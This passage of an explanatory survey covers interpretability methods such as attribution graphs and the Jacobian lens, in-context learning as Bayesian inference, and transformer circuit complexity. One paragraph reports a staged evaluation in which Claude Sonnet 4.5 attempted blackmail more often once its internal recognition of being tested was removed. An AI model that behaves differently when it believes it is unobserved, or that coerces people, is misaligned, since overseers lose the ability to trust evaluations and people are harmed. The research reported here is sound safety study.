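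When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. This mismatch plausibly arises because a model learns to explain addition by predicting explanations that people wrote, while training separately shapes the features that do the addition. The training loss doesn't require the two to agree, so a model's description of its own method is weak evidence about that method.

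The last-digit feature was also active in a text that only implied a sum, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 was published in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model reuses one component in very different texts, although the researchers don't know how it recognises that a citation calls for addition.

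These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the network does. Because the graphs hold attention weights fixed, they also miss any step that works by changing where a head attends. When the model gave the opposite of "small", the features for "opposite" worked largely this way, so the graph missed the main connection. The published cases show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reasons in steps and plans ahead, but they can't show how often.

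### The Jacobian lens

Training a dictionary of millions of features is expensive. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper method that needs only derivatives of the network. Like the logit lens, their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an intermediate vector into a ranked list of tokens, but it first multiplies the vector by a matrix $J_\ell$ that stands in for the remaining layers:

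$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_\ell h)\big).$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ changes the final vector at position $t'$. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and every $t'$ from $t$ onwards. A token therefore ranks high if the vector tends to make the model produce it, now or later, in many kinds of context. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

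Counting later positions matters because a model can recall a word before that word is likely to be the next token. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of comments by invited experts that Anthropic published alongside the paper. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it recalls "basketball" at the name, where that word is very unlikely to come next but fairly likely to come up soon.

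*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer open model, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22–24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Each token $v$ has its own direction at each layer, the J-lens vector $j_v$, which is the row for $v$ in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than entries in the residual stream, so combinations of J-lens vectors can in general rebuild any vector at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as the set of vectors of the form

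$$\sum_{v \in S} c_v\, j_v, \qquad c_v \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k,$$

with $k$ usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a vector is the nearest point in this set, and the rest is whatever remains. The J-space part typically accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the network's vectors.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

"The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" should continue with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens ranks it high in the middle layers. To test whether the answer depends on it, the researchers put the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V$ and find the two coordinates $c = V^{\dagger}h$ that best describe $h$ in terms of them ($V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$). They then exchange the coordinates:

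$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries. If $c$ is (5, 1), for example, the swap subtracts 4 times the "spider" vector and adds 4 times the "ant" vector. Everything in $h$ that is perpendicular to both stays the same. After this change at every position across a band of layers, the model's top answer is "6".

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the alternative became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

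In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, such as "8" for "6", which suggests that the network represents the intermediate first and then uses it. The same results could arise without a second step if the vector for "spider" overlapped with the vector for "8", because swapping the animals would then also swap the answers directly. But in that case, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

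To measure how much the J-space contributes, the researchers needed a representation of the intermediate concept that did not come from the J-lens. They averaged the internal vectors from many prompts that implied the same concept and subtracted the average for all concepts. They split the resulting probe into a J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions.

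| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The fall from 28% to 6% means that the larger part of the probe acts mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

The J-lens also picks up plans and longer calculations. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end.

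Replacing the vector for France with the one for China changed the answers about capital, language and continent to match, as expected if the network uses the same vector for France across different questions. However, across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Failures were most common where the J-lens had shown the original concept only weakly, so the network may represent some concepts in directions that the lens does not detect.

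### Tasks that don't depend on the J-space

When Sonnet 4.5 reads a Spanish passage, the J-lens shows "Spanish". After Gurnee and colleagues swapped this for "French", the model named the language as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages. The network must therefore represent the language in at least one other way, which it uses for writing.

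In another test, the J-lens showed the relevant information only when a question required it. To continue a text with lines of equal width, the model must track how many characters each line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed it from F to S.

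The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens the model was about to write. In the strongest version, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. It barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or extracting answers from a passage. Performance on translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions without answer options fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematical word problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

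Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic and the others flexible. The distinction fits the Spanish and line-width tests, but the researchers can't yet predict which group a new task will fall into. If "automatic" just means that the model can still do a task after the J-space is removed, the label doesn't explain why it can.

### The comparison with a global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s as an account of human consciousness. In his theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel without awareness, and a person becomes aware of a piece of information when it enters a small shared workspace that all these processes can read.

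Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function. The model can report what the J-space contains and use it in many tasks, and instructions can change the contents. For instance, when Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence while the J-lens showed "orange". The J-space also holds a limited amount at once. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, but many stand for related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

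The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in their commentary but also list differences between the model and the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas information travels through the model's layers only once in a forward pass. A model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. The J-space also shares its neurons with all the other processing, while their theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace cells.

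They also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which a stimulus enters human awareness. In further experiments, the Anthropic team gave the model a blend of the embeddings of two country names. In the early layers, the internal vector changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was usually close to the vector for one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but Dehaene and Naccache say it is still unclear whether the model's capacity limits are like those in humans.

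Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that some representations in these models are unusually available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form one connected system, as a workspace would. They point out that the J-lens selects vectors for their effect on later output, which is partly why one would expect many parts of the network to respond strongly to them. The paper also does not show that the rest of the network consists of separate specialised modules, which the original theory requires.

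None of this shows whether a model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness is nothing more than this kind of availability, while Butlin and colleagues are very uncertain whether it is enough.

### Objections and an outside replication

The J-lens needs no replacement model, but it has its own flaws. It substitutes one average matrix for layers whose effect depends on the prompt. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the network connects them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and most lists from the first third of the network are noise. The researchers can't tell whether these early layers contain nothing the model could put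 into words or the lens fails to read what is there.

Removing J-lens vectors can also have more than one effect. In a staged scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive, the researchers removed vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that the model's internal recognition of the test had helped prevent blackmail. Nanda objects that the intervention also makes the model less likely to write those words, and that writing them affects what it does next. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the unspoken recognition.

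Both Anthropic studies examine the company's own models, whose parameters are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the interventions on them. Nanda and two junior researchers received an early draft and tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the J-lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Swapping concepts weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction, and the experiments with several languages worked. The experiments on rhymes and multi-step arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable.

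The most awkward result came from the two-step questions on Qwen, where swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate. One would expect the reverse in the middle layers if the network found the intermediate first. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be close to the vector for "France" plus a direction for "capital city", in which case swapping countries would shift the answer without any second step. He still considers the core claims replicated, and the evidence from Claude convinces him that networks store intermediate results in a form that many of their parts can use. On Qwen, the evidence that such results are readable is stronger than the evidence that two-step answers depend on them.

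## Learning from the prompt as statistical inference

A computer picks one of two coins at random and doesn't show which. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 30%. If the chosen coin lands heads three times in a row, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.95 that it is the 80% coin. The best forecast for the next toss averages the two coins' chances of heads, weighted by the probability of each coin, which gives 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.775.

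Many researchers describe in-context learning as statistical inference. They treat the prompt as evidence about a hidden cause, such as a topic or a task, and the model's prediction as an average over the causes that could have produced the prompt. This is a claim about which function the network computes, so it is compatible with induction heads and function vectors, which are part of how the network computes it.

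### Why the ideal predictor averages over explanations

Suppose every training text arises in two steps. A hidden explanation $\theta$ (a coin, a topic, an author, a task) occurs with probability $\pi(\theta)$, and the tokens then follow a distribution that depends on it. By the ordinary rules of probability, the next token has the distribution

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid x_{<t}), \qquad p(\theta \mid x_{<t}) \propto \pi(\theta)\, p(x_{<t} \mid \theta).$$

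Statisticians call $\pi$ the prior, the weights $p(\theta \mid x_{<t})$ the posterior, and the weighted average the posterior predictive distribution. This distribution is the ideal next-token predictor because it gives the source's own probabilities, which minimise the cross-entropy loss. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves this for prompts made of labelled examples.

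The theorem describes an ideal predictor and doesn't establish whether any real network comes close to it. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, it holds for every architecture, so it can't show that a transformer can represent this function or that training finds it. It also doesn't constrain predictions in contexts that the source never produces, because those contexts don't affect the loss. A predictor can satisfy the theorem without representing $\theta$, for example by using an enormous table with the right probabilities for each context. The same distribution of texts can usually be divided into hidden explanations in many ways, so researchers testing whether a model is Bayesian have to specify the explanations and their prior probabilities.

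Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate a model's distance from the ideal from the uncertainty that no model could remove. If $f$ is the hidden value to estimate, $M$ the model's answer and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ the posterior mean, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - M)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(M_{\text{Bayes}} - M)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f \mid \text{context})\big].$$

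After three heads, the variance of the unknown coin's heads probability is about 0.012. A model that answers 0.7 instead of 0.775 adds about 0.006 of squared error to that. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the added error shrinks as training prompts become longer and more numerous, and that it can grow when the inputs at test time differ from those in training. However, the proof covers a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example the same weight. Unlike a language model, such a network can't change its answer when the examples are reordered.

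### Few-shot prompts as evidence about a task

In 2021, Xie and colleagues used this idea to explain few-shot prompts. They modelled documents with hidden Markov models, processes that move randomly between hidden states and emit tokens that depend on the current state. Each document follows one of many such processes, and a transformer trained on the mixture can predict the next token by inferring which process generated the document. On this account, a few-shot prompt identifies a task the model learned in training rather than teaching it a new one.

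A few examples can be enough to identify the task with high probability. Suppose one text in a hundred is a list of opposites, and a pair such as "hot: cold" is 20 times as probable in such a list as in other text. Each pair multiplies the odds that the text is a list of opposites by 20, so the probability rises from 1% to 17% after one pair, 80% after two and 99% after three. In Wakayama and Suzuki's setting, too, uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

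Ordinary text, however, rarely strings together unrelated examples in a fixed format as a few-shot prompt does, and the theorem about the ideal predictor guarantees little about contexts that are very rare in training.

Experiments with wrong answers in the prompt have had mixed results. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), cites a finding by Min and colleagues that the format of the examples often matters more than whether their answers are right. That makes sense if the format is enough to identify a familiar task. But *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) describes models that adapt to deliberately swapped labels, such as "negative" for favourable reviews. How quickly they adapt depends on their size.

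Dalal and Misra treat the prior as if it were a number of earlier examples. If the prior is worth 19 examples of the usual label and one of the swapped label, the swapped label has probability $(1+n)/(20+n)$ after $n$ examples that use it. This is 24% after five examples and 50% after 18. With a weaker prior, it would reach 50% after fewer examples. Bayesian inference can therefore fit both a model that ignores wrong answers and one that quickly adopts them, so a stricter test needs a task with a known prior.

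### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks for which they could calculate the posterior exactly. They call these tasks Bayesian wind tunnels. In one of them, a random rule pairs each of 20 items with a different one of 20 labels, which mathematicians call a bijection. The network sees some of the pairs and must predict the label of a new item. After $k$ pairs, the remaining $20-k$ labels are equally probable, so the uncertainty in bits is

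$$H(k) = \log_2(20-k).$$

It starts at 4.32 bits, falls to 3.32 after ten pairs, and reaches zero after nineteen. The first pair removes only 0.07 bits, while the nineteenth removes a whole bit by reducing two possible labels to one. The paper is therefore wrong to say that each pair removes one bit.

There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such rules, and the network was trained on fewer than ten million, so it could not have memorised them. A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average, according to the paper's text, or 0.007 according to its comparison table. Two distributions can have the same uncertainty and still differ, so the researchers also compared the full distributions, which nearly matched. To get this right, the network only has to spread the probability evenly over the labels it hasn't seen yet, which doesn't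 require representing $10^{18}$ hypotheses.

A second task, tracking a hidden Markov model, requires more calculation. Suppose a machine is either working or faulty, and switches from one to the other with probability 0.1 at each step. It shows a green light 80% of the time when working and 30% when faulty. If both states are equally probable at first, a green light raises the probability of "working" to 0.73. By the next step the machine may have switched, which lowers this to 0.68. The same two operations, applied to every observation $o_t$, make up the forward algorithm:

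$$b_t(i) = \frac{r_t(i)\,E_i(o_t)}{\sum_k r_t(k)\,E_k(o_t)}, \qquad r_{t+1}(j) = \sum_i b_t(i)\,T_{ij}.$$

Here $r_t(i)$ is the probability of state $i$ just before the observation $o_t$, and $b_t(i)$ is its probability just after. $E_i$ gives the probability of each observation in state $i$, and $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The researchers used five states and five symbols. Every sequence had new values of $E$ and $T$, which the network received at the start.

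A nine-layer transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on sequences of 20 observations, had an error of 0.000075 bits at that length. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 bits at 50, with no jump after the twentieth. This suggests that the network learned a general method rather than one that works only up to position 20. A version without attention in the top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 observations, but 1.79 bits at 50.

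The researchers also trained an LSTM, a Mamba network and a plain MLP. An LSTM is an older recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. Mamba is newer and also keeps a fixed-size state, but what it keeps and discards depends on the current token. The MLP received the whole context as one long input. On a third task, the networks had to recall which target went with a given cue in a list of pairs. The paper gives the length of this list as 16 in one place and 64 in another.

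| Network | Bijection, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating probabilities when the hidden state changes, and looking up an earlier item by its content. They credit transformers with all three, Mamba with the first two, and LSTMs with only the first. Attention suits lookup because a query can match a key at any earlier position, whereas a recurrent network must already have the pair in its memory. But they identified each ability from a single task, so their explanation mostly restates the table until someone tests it on new tasks.

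Differences in training may also explain some of the results in the table. On the hidden Markov model, the transformer in the comparison was off by 0.049 bits, about 650 times the error of a transformer of nearly the same size that the researchers had tuned for the task. That gap is far larger than the one between the transformer and Mamba in the comparison. The researchers say that their results describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, and that a better starting point for Mamba might narrow the gaps.

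A fourth task, regression with three unknown weights, gave a less exact match. The transformer's predictions diverged from the correct distribution by 0.034 nats (about 0.05 bits) on average, compared with 0.22 nats for an MLP of the same size. The experiments show that small transformers can learn to approximate the posterior predictive distribution very closely when every training example requires it. Text is much less uniform than the training data in these experiments, and no one knows its true posterior.

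### Belief states in the residual stream

A network could produce the right probabilities without representing the hidden state internally. To look for such a representation, researchers treat each posterior as a point in space. With three hidden states, the posterior consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so the point always lies in a triangle. At each corner one state is certain, and at the centre all three are equally likely. Each new observation moves the point according to the forward algorithm. Researchers call these points belief states, though the term doesn't imply belief in the human sense.

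Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and then fitted a linear probe to the residual stream. The probe recovered the correct posterior over the hidden states, according to *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026). The network's vectors therefore contained the geometry of the triangle, up to a linear transformation.

A belief state can contain more information than predicting the next symbol requires. With three hidden states and two symbols, it takes two numbers to specify a posterior but only one to specify the probability of the next symbol. Two contexts can therefore give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for the one after it. A network that represents the full posterior keeps this difference, and later positions can use it, though the probe alone doesn't show that they do.

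Agarwal and colleagues found a related pattern in Mamba, which had tracked the hidden state well. On the task with five hidden states, its final vectors formed five clusters, according to which state was most probable. A linear function of these vectors explained 40% of the variation in the correct uncertainty, compared with 0.4% for the vectors of the LSTM, which had failed the task.

### Attention as gradient descent

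A rival account says that the network fits a small model to the examples in the prompt, much as a training program would. Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to find a slope $w$ such that $y = wx$. Gradient descent starts with $w = 0$ and repeatedly moves $w$ in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. With the average squared error

$$\ell(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w x_i - y_i)^2,$$

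one step of size $\eta$ from zero gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i, \qquad w_1 x_q = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_q x_i)\,y_i,$$

where $x_q$ is the new input. The expression on the right has the form of an attention head. The query is $x_q$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the $y_i$, and each value gets a weight proportional to the product of query and key. The only difference is that there is no softmax, so researchers call this linear attention.

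For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.4 and the query 3, the products of the query and the keys are 3 and 6. The weighted sum of the values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6, which matches the prediction from a slope of 2. One step is enough here because 0.4 is exactly the right step size for these inputs. With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same layer would predict 12, although the slope is still 2.

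A model with more layers can take more steps. With a step size of 0.2 on the original pairs, the prediction is 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three, so each step halves the remaining error.

Ott reviews evidence that trained networks do something similar. Akyürek and colleagues found that the outputs of transformers trained on linear regression closely match those of standard methods, including gradient descent and ridge regression. Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers trained on such tasks approximate gradient descent and can learn more advanced versions of it. Ahn and colleagues studied a simplified transformer with linear attention and proved that the best one-layer solution takes one step of gradient descent, with the gradient multiplied by a matrix suited to the typical inputs.

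Ott's analysis shows that the best solution can look less like ordinary gradient descent. In a linear transformer with two layers that share their parameters and two-dimensional inputs, the best matrix only rescales the gradient when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient.

The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts overlap on regression. Suppose the slope has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the answers contain noise with variance 1. The posterior mean of the slope is then

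$$\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + 1} = \frac{10}{6} \approx 1.67,$$

which predicts 5 for the query 3. This is below 6 because the prior favours small slopes. A single gradient step of size 1/3 also predicts 5. Gradient descent could therefore be the method by which a network approximates the Bayesian answer, and matching predictions on a few prompts can't separate the two accounts. Gradient descent produces just one slope, however, whereas a posterior also specifies how uncertain that slope is.

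The case for gradient descent is much weaker for language models. The networks that Ott reviews learned from regression problems, not from text. The construction also needs each $x_i$ and $y_i$ in the same vector, while a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" puts them at separate positions, though an earlier attention head could bring them together. More seriously, two pairs of words contain far too little information to fit a rule that gives the opposite of every adjective. The model must have already learned the opposites, and the experiments on function vectors suggest that the examples mainly identify which known task to perform. Language models may use something like gradient descent when a prompt contains a numerical pattern, but showing this would require finding the steps inside such a model and changing them.

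### When models memorise tasks and when they generalise

A network trained on many versions of a task can respond to a new prompt by finding the best match among the versions it has seen, or by applying a rule that works for all versions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes both strategies as Bayesian predictors with different priors. The memorising predictor's prior contains only the training tasks, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from.

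Suppose a network has been trained on draws from only two urns, one with 30% red balls and the other with 70%, and is then given ten draws, nine of them red. The memorising predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the 70% urn, so it gives the next ball a probability of about 0.70 of being red. The generalising predictor treats all proportions of red balls as equally probable before the draws, which gives (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83. The memorising predictor does better if the balls come from one of the two training urns, and the generalising predictor does better if they come from a new one.

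Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on urns, linear regression and a classification task, varying the number of training tasks. Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network first generalised and then moved towards memorising as training continued. This order may seem odd, because the memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks from the start.

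The researchers explain the order by a trade-off between loss and complexity. They model the network's output as a mixture of the two predictors and give the memorising one the weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

$N$ is the amount of training, $L_M$ and $L_G$ are the losses of the memorising and generalising predictors on the training tasks, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure their complexity. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. Early in training, the complexity term is larger and favours the general rule because it is short. As training continues, the difference in loss counts for more, and the weight shifts to memorising. More tasks make the memorised list longer, which delays the shift. The formula predicts that this delay grows faster than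 the number of tasks, as it did in experiments with the urns.

With only these three constants, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including for combinations of training time and number of tasks left out of the fit. On regression, for example, it explained about 97% of the variation on average. Wider MLP layers made networks memorise more, and the formula accounted for this with a smaller penalty for complexity.

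The ideal measure of a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it, which cannot be computed in general. The researchers instead used the compressed size of each predictor's code and data, which they acknowledge is only loosely related to how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement. They also fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks. The formula would be hard to apply to a language model because nobody can list all the tasks in its training text.

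Some earlier researchers called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian because it isn't the best predictor for the tasks the network had seen. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is the best predictor for the wider distribution of tasks, and can also be the best for a learner that prefers simple solutions. They think it is more useful to ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. That is reasonable, but nearly any behaviour is optimal under some set of assumptions. Their account is informative because a formula with three constants predicts results it was not fitted to.

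Aswadi and colleagues question a different step, the comparison of predictions, because two posteriors with different shapes can have the same average and so produce the same prediction. To recover the whole posterior, they had a network continue a prompt many times and estimated the hidden quantity from each completed sequence. For a network trained on coin tosses, they used a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros. The share of ones in each completed sequence is one sample from the network's implied posterior, and the samples closely matched the correct distribution. The same method with an empty prompt gives the implied prior.

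With this method they again found memorising at low task diversity, generalising at high diversity, and the shift from generalising to memorising during training. On urns, the posterior showed the effect of task diversity when the predictions for the same prompts did not. But on regression prompts from outside the training tasks, the recovered samples matched neither predictor. The researchers can't tell whether the network really behaved differently or the method's assumptions failed. They also don't know whether the method would work on large language models.

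### The martingale test

For a language model, no one knows the prior, but some consequences of Bayesian prediction hold whatever the prior is. Suppose the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian predictor for such data must then give the next observation and every later one the same probabilities, as long as it has seen nothing new:

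$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1.$$

This is the martingale property. Suppose every bias of a coin is equally probable beforehand and the first toss is heads. The probability of heads on the second toss is then 2/3. If the second toss is heads, the probability for the third rises to 3/4; otherwise it falls to 1/2. Before the second toss, the probability of heads on the third is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as for the second. A predictor that drifts towards heads as it generates imaginary tosses would violate this property, because its own samples have changed its forecast without adding any evidence.

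In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the test on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They gave each model a list of random draws and had it generate many continuations. They then checked whether the average stayed constant along the continuations and whether neighbouring draws were more closely related than distant ones. For comparison, they computed the same statistics for a standard Bayesian predictor.

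When models continued a prompt of 50 coin tosses with 25 more, most stayed within the range expected for the Bayesian predictor, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Models failed more often when they generated 100 tosses. When the draws were numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on continuations half as long as the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

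Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the prompt grew. For a Bayesian predictor of a coin's bias, four times as many tosses should roughly halve the spread of the estimates. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the correct rate. The researchers suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin tosses.

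They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, and warn against using such a model to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial. The order of the patients doesn't matter, but the model's forecast could depend on the order in which it generates them.

The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than those on short ones. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step will make at least one error in 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, so they kept the continuations short and removed outliers. Such occasional errors can't easily explain the failures on normally distributed numbers, which occurred in most models at a moderate length.

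The test also assumes that the model should treat the draws as exchangeable. Lists of numbers in ordinary text often have trends or repeating patterns, and an ideal predictor of such text would allow for them. It could then fail the martingale test while still being Bayesian about a wider set of explanations. After "1, 2, 3", for example, its forecasts for the next number and the one after it should differ. This objection weakens with longer prompts, because 100 draws with no trend are good evidence that none exists. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that these models handle random draws as a standard Bayesian statistician would, but weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues' idea that a prompt helps a model identify a familiar task.

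Later evidence is also mixed. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) cite work by Jayasekera and colleagues in which changing the prompt and the inference procedure reduced the violations but did not eliminate them. They also cite studies in which models behaved like Bayesian predictors on average, while individual outputs systematically departed from Bayes' rule. Networks explicitly designed to approximate Bayesian inference can also fail related tests, so the failures are not unique to language models.

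Papamarkou and colleagues recommend moving the Bayesian calculation out of the language model and into the program that controls it. When a system writes code, for instance, the controlling program could track the probability that the code will pass its tests, update it after each message from a model or a tool, and run another check only when the expected benefit outweighs the resources it would use.

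## What one pass can compute and what written reasoning adds

A forward pass applies the same number of layers to a prompt of ten tokens as to one of ten thousand, but some problems seem to need a longer chain of calculations as the input grows. Suppose five cups, A to E, are in a row, and a prompt lists swaps by position: 1 and 4, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2. The order changes from ABCDE to DBCAE, then DCBAE, then CDBAE. Someone who follows a thousand swaps this way updates the order a thousand times, each time starting from the previous result. A network with 50 layers has only 50 stages for the whole list, although it can do many calculations in parallel at each stage.

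### Circuits and the cups

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that compute with zeros and ones. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps the calculation takes if gates work in parallel. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length $n$, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Four classes of problem matter here. In the first three, the number of gates must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

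- AC⁰: the depth is the same for all input lengths, and the gates are NOT, AND and OR, where AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰: the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make it possible to count, multiply and sort.
- NC¹: AND and OR gates take only two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to $\log n$.
- P: all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

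Theorists usually also require the circuits to be uniform, meaning that one simple program can generate the circuit for any length. Each class then contains the one before it:

$$\text{AC}^0 \subsetneq \text{TC}^0 \subseteq \text{NC}^1 \subseteq \text{P}.$$

AC⁰ is provably weaker than TC⁰, because TC⁰ circuits can compute majority and AC⁰ circuits can't. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ equals P.

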